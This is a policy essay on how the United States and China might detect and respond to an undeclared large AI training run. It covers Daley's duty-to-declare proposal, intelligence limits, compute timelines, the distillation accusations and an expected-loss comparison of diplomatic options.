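It is unclear what would count as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A hidden training run would fit the term badly, because nothing has gone wrong from the point of view of the state conducting it. Still, a state can use an emergency channel to make a complaint. War on the Rocks recounts that President Obama used the hotline to Moscow on 31 October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. But this works only if the other side answers. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach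 their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that a dialogue there would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers to "any military decisions" in one remark and only to major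 military actions in another.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so a state could train any model without breaking it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says the two governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November.

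An agreement to limit AI training does not look close. Trump says in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes," and that he is "not looking to open it up" to China because America leads by at least a year. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

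### A duty to declare

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) contains the most useful proposal for working out how a government might respond. It proposes a deliberately modest agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on specified chips. A run above that threshold would be legal if the state declared it and let others monitor it. The agreement would be meant to give warning, and neither side would have to stop developing AI.

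Under Daley's proposal, national laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that they could not alter undetected. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare these records with chip inventories. When the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would request managed access, in which inspectors see only what they need to. Daley also wants a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as stricter inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. He leaves the parties to agree in advance which breaches are significant and what the consequences will be, and he suggests no time limits.

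Other proposals go further. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superhuman AI, published a draft agreement that would ban large training runs. It provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites and lets the other members take protective measures if a dangerous project continues.

A state that has broken a ban has to abandon the training run, whereas a state that has failed to declare a run can declare it late, admit monitors and continue. It can also blame a company for misreading the rules, and this may be true, since a government may not know what every laboratory on its territory is doing. A private complaint therefore has a better chance of success under Daley's agreement, which imposes a duty to declare, than under a ban, because the accused state has much less to give up.

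The proposed penalties are weaker than they look because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. The best chip that Chinese companies can buy under license is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said in November that they were ordering few, so a threat to withdraw those licenses would put little pressure on Beijing. China can also retaliate. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, China's Commerce Ministry extended a pause in its export curbs on gallium and other minerals on 24 November, but it had also said that new American chip rules violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. When two governments already restrict trade for other reasons, a suspected violator may doubt that returning to compliance would bring it any relief.

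Daley assumes that each side values being warned more than being able to surprise the other, which he thinks is plausible if neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that believes it is ahead and could gain a decisive advantage would have little reason to accept monitoring. Trump's remarks in September sound much closer to that view than to the one Daley assumes.

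### What intelligence could see

A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips in a building with networks, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Satellites can photograph the construction and the power lines, and analysts can track orders for chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Daley says analysts could combine these signs with hiring, scientific publications and supply-chain movements. An insider could tell a state what the chips were being used for, but if the state then made a specific accusation, it could reveal who the insider was.

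Most of this evidence shows that a site can train a large model, but very little shows that it is doing so. The same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis or military programs. It was clear from a map that the Krasnoyarsk radar faced the wrong way, but a data center, like the tunnel at Fordow, looks much the same from above whatever is happening inside.

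An outsider who knew that a site was training a model might still not know how large the run was. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a site has enough chips to perform that many in 27 days. In 40 days it could perform about 1.5 × 10^26. But if half the chips were being used to answer customers' questions, the training run would have used only about 0.7 × 10^26 and would still be legal. The United States had similar trouble estimating the yields of Soviet nuclear tests. A developer might also divide a run among several firms or countries, and outsiders would then have to find the parts and add them up.

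Inspectors could settle many of these doubts by looking at the machines' records, but they might also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, and how a leading laboratory organizes its work. Daley argues that better analysis increases this risk, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also draw other conclusions from the same data, even years later if someone has stored it. A state that is complying with the treaty therefore has a serious reason to refuse access.

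The threshold is a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers can get more capability from the same amount of computation, and some models also gain abilities by using more computation when they answer a question. A legal run may therefore produce a more capable model than an illegal one did two years earlier. Daley defends the threshold as a near-term warning sign. A government that detects an undeclared run still has to judge how much the resulting model would matter before deciding how much to risk in response.

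### Twenty-seven days

The size of a site gives some idea of how long a government would have. An Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work that went on sale in 2022, needs about 1.4 kilowatts if one includes its share of the cooling and other equipment. A site that draws 150 megawatts can therefore power about 107,000 of them. Each can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, and if training achieves 40 percent of that, the whole site performs

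107,000 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 4.2 × 10^19 operations a second.

At that rate it reaches 10^26 operations in about 27 days and 10^27 in about 270. Doubling the number of chips would halve the time, and newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity.

A 30-day private exchange would outlast the smaller run. If the detecting state noticed the run on day 10, it would have 17 days left. The 1975 special session on the SA-5 radar also lasted 17 days, but it began only after the two governments had arranged it and American officials had spent months studying the evidence. A 30-day exchange would take up about a ninth of the larger run, so the detecting state could still organize a public response afterwards.

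Construction gives earlier warning than the run does, because a 150-megawatt site takes far longer than 27 days to build. But building a data center breaks no rule, so under Daley's agreement the detecting state would have no violation to allege until an undeclared run had started or passed the threshold, depending on how the parties wrote the duty. It could still ask questions when the chips arrive and seek a declaration of what the site is for. An AI agreement could make the obligation apply earlier, as the ABM Treaty did for radars, by requiring states to register large clusters before switching them on.

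### Once the run is over

The deadline matters because a training run produces a file of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Daley writes that a regime that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Outsiders can watch a state destroy a missile or a radar, but no inspector could confirm that it had deleted every copy of a file.

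After that, the detecting state can still punish the violator, but it cannot restore the earlier situation. It could demand limits on the model's use, since running a large model for many users also takes a lot of chips. It could also train a similar model itself, which would be legal under a duty to declare as long as it did so openly. Iklé would have called this a restorative measure, but it would leave the violator with any advantage it had gained from going first.

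News of a covert training run might also start a race. Other states could respond by breaking the agreement themselves, as they might after discovering a secret nuclear program. But a neighbor would need years to build a bomb, whereas a rival with a large data center could start an undeclared run the same week. Companies might react too, even where their governments preferred restraint. Others would react more strongly the more decisive they thought the lead was. If they expected the covert model to be only a few months ahead of theirs, they might not think it worth breaking the agreement.

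Much of the evidence would belong to companies. Cloud providers know who rents their machines, and chip makers know what they have shipped and to whom. A government that relies on their records has to tell more people about its suspicion, and it cannot fully control what they do with that information. Some companies will want to protect a customer or embarrass a competitor. Lim and Kok describe private-sector involvement as a key element missing from Bessent's proposed arrangement.

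Foreign companies may be able to stop a suspected training run as well as supply evidence of it, because a company that rents out the machines can switch them off. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centers abroad, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, The Straits Times reports. If a suspected run uses rented machines, the detecting state could approach the company, or the government of the country where it operates, before raising the matter with the suspected state. Washington did something similar when it quietly consulted South Korea's nuclear suppliers.

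In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. The rules may slow Chinese AI training, but if they also move it from foreign data centers to ones in China, fewer outsiders will be able to notice or stop an undeclared training run.

### Two accusations made without a treaty

American officials have already accused Chinese AI companies of wrongdoing, although not of breaking a treaty. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is a common and legitimate technique, but the agencies said that six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had distilled American models without permission, sending them millions of requests since at least late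 2024.

The agencies made this charge in a public document that anyone could redistribute. They named the accused companies, described the routes the requests had taken, including a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations," and told American developers how to defend themselves. They had good reason to publish, because many companies needed the warning and a confidential note to Beijing would not have helped them block the requests. The details also showed the accused companies which of their routes the Americans had noticed, but blocking a route reveals that anyway.

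They were more cautious about the Chinese government, which they said was "likely" aware of the campaigns. Knowing about a campaign falls far short of ordering it, and the difference would matter in a treaty dispute, where the first question for Beijing would be whether it had directed a company's hidden training run, tolerated it or failed to notice it. They also judged the conduct against the American companies' terms of use, which no state had promised to respect.

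*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) notes that the accusation came only weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. A Chinese embassy spokesman called it a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry. Yet Bessent and He met 12 days after the agencies published the accusation, and the summit went ahead and produced the incident channel. A state can evidently accuse another in public and still hold private talks with it, at least when both leaders want the talks and the accusation doesn't require them to do anything. An accusation that Beijing had broken a commitment to Washington would be harder to set aside.

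Companies can also make accusations. Shepard mentions that in June Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. A government that wanted to raise a covert training run privately might find that a company with the same evidence had already published it.

The other accusation, by contrast, came from an unnamed American official, who claimed in a news report in early 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a model on advanced chips that the United States had banned from export to China. If the claim was true, it involved a breach of American export law. Outsiders could not tell whether the government had authorized the official to speak, and no named agency was accountable for the claim. An anonymous statement lets a government avoid committing itself, but it also alerts the company that somebody has noticed its chips.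 The government may therefore make its source less useful without convincing anyone who did not already believe the charge.

### Comparing the options by expected loss

A simple calculation with invented values shows how these considerations combine. The detecting state loses 100 points if a covert run finishes, 40 if it makes a false public accusation, and 15 if it loses an intelligence source. If it goes public and the run finishes anyway, it loses another 50 because rivals start racing.

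Suppose the government is 64 percent confident that a covert run is under way, the figure that a single suggestive sign produced in the earlier example of digging at a test site. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5 percent chance that the run stops for some other reason. A private complaint has a 35 percent chance of stopping it and a 30 percent chance of exposing the source. A public accusation has a 45 percent chance of stopping it and a 90 percent chance of exposing the source. The expected loss from a private complaint is then

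0.64 × 0.65 × 100 + 0.30 × 15 = 46.1

The same method gives the other totals:

| Option | Run finishes | Rivals race | False charge | Source lost | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 60.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.8 |
| Complain privately | 41.6 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 46.1 |
| Go public | 35.2 | 17.6 | 14.4 | 13.5 | 80.7 |

The private complaint is clearly best. Going public stops a few more training runs, which reduces losses by 6.4 points, but it adds 41 points of other losses. Even if nobody raced, going public would be worse than silence, with a total loss of 63.1 points.

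With these numbers, a private complaint only has to raise the chance of stopping the run from 5 percent to a little over 12 percent to be better than silence. The choice depends more on how much harm the run would do. If a finished run did less than about 23 points of harm instead of 100, the risk to the source would outweigh the benefit of complaining, and the government should keep watching and say nothing. A small breach of a threshold that better training methods have already made outdated might well do that little harm.

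Going public becomes the better choice if confidence rises to 95 percent, the chance that exposure stops the run rises to 70 percent, and there is no risk of a race. Its expected loss is then 44.0, against 66.3 for a private complaint. High confidence alone is not enough. If exposure still had only a 45 percent chance of stopping the run, the private complaint would remain slightly better at 95 percent confidence, by 66.3 to 67.8, even with no race. With a 70 percent chance and no race, going public is better once confidence passes about 65 percent.

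A government considering going public should therefore put as much effort into working out what would make the suspected state stop as into confirming that it has cheated. Exposure is more likely to work if the training run has months to go, if the state depends on foreign chips or rented machines that others can withhold, and if outsiders can check the charge themselves, as they could at Krasnoyarsk. A 27-day run in a state's own data center, known only from an informant, meets none of these conditions.

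Keeping quiet is the best option if no response is likely to stop the run. Suppose each option has a 5 percent chance of stopping it, and the government's confidence is again 64 percent. The expected loss is then 60.8 points for keeping quiet and 65.3 for a private complaint, which puts the source at risk without making the run any more likely to stop. If the government expects the later discovery of its silence to add more than the 4.5-point difference, it should complain privately. The two options would be equal if, for example, the government had a 15 percent chance of being found out and discovery did 30 points of damage to its relations with allies and legislators.

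The calculation treats the options as alternatives, but a government can complain privately and then go public. Suppose the private complaint has failed and has removed any doubt that the run is real. Staying quiet would then mean losing the full 100 points. A public accusation would add to the risk for the source and might start a race, so it would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 39 percent chance of stopping the run, not far below the original 45 percent. Without the risk of a race, a 9 percent chance would be enough. If most of the run has taken place during the private exchange, the chance of stopping it will be lower and the threat to go public will be empty, as the suspected state can work out.

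The numbers leave out some dangers. A warned state might speed up the run or move the work elsewhere, and a mistaken private complaint may also do some harm. The results also depend heavily on the chances of stopping the run. A government would know less about these than about any of the other figures, because no state has yet tried to stop another's training run by diplomacy.

### What to settle before a dispute

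The parties could agree in advance to change several of these numbers. They would need a channel for confidential complaints about training, separate from the emergency channel or at least with a clear mandate to cover both. The Standing Consultative Commission is a reasonable model for confidentiality but not for the timetable. An AI commission would need officials on duty every day who could receive a complaint and had the authority to ask a company for its records that night.

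The deadline for an answer has to be shorter than the training run. Suppose a state's agencies notice a 27-day run on day 10 and take three days to agree on a complaint. If the suspected state has to answer within two days and admit inspectors within another five, the inspectors arrive on day 20 and have a week to establish what is happening. Each extra day the detecting state spends deliberating shortens that week by a day. The deadline should depend on the size of the site, because 30 days may be adequate at a smaller site where the run takes 270.

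A pause during the inquiry would relieve much of this pressure. If the suspected state had to suspend the disputed work when it received the complaint, on day 13, 14 days of training would remain however long the inquiry took. Developers regularly save a model's progress during training, so an innocent developer could resume where it had stopped and would lose mainly time and the use of its chips. The pause should cover only the disputed work, or it would also shut down every lawful service at the same site. Somebody would have to confirm that the chips were idle, which would require continuous reporting from the machines of the kind Daley recommends.

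States could abuse a right to demand pauses. Three unfounded complaints, each followed by a seven-day pause, would stretch a 27-day run to 48 days, and that delay might greatly help a rival. The parties would have to limit how often each could invoke the right, and they would probably argue about the number. In 1963, as Daley recalls, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

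Finally, someone other than the suspected state must be able to receive secret evidence. The kind of international body Carnegie and Carson recommend for this is awkward to combine with Daley's secretariat. If the United States and China run the secretariat jointly, each may see the other's evidence against it. Daley also wants the inspected party to be able to verify what the monitors have collected about it. That is a sensible protection against spying through inspections, but it could not apply to an informant's report.

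The two kinds of information could follow separate routes. A few cleared experts, perhaps from countries that both sides accept, could examine the secret evidence and decide only whether it justified a request for access. The joint secretariat would then carry out the inspection and base its finding on what it saw there, which the suspected state could check. An informant's report could then start an inquiry even if it didn't prove a violation. Daley proposes a similar panel, either with security clearances or with the trust of both sides, for sensitive tests of the monitoring system. He warns that the panel cannot give the two governments a shared view of the facts if the parties don't trust its members or how they handle information. The parties would have to choose the experts before the first complaint, because once there is a suspect, each government will judge candidates by how they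 are likely to decide.
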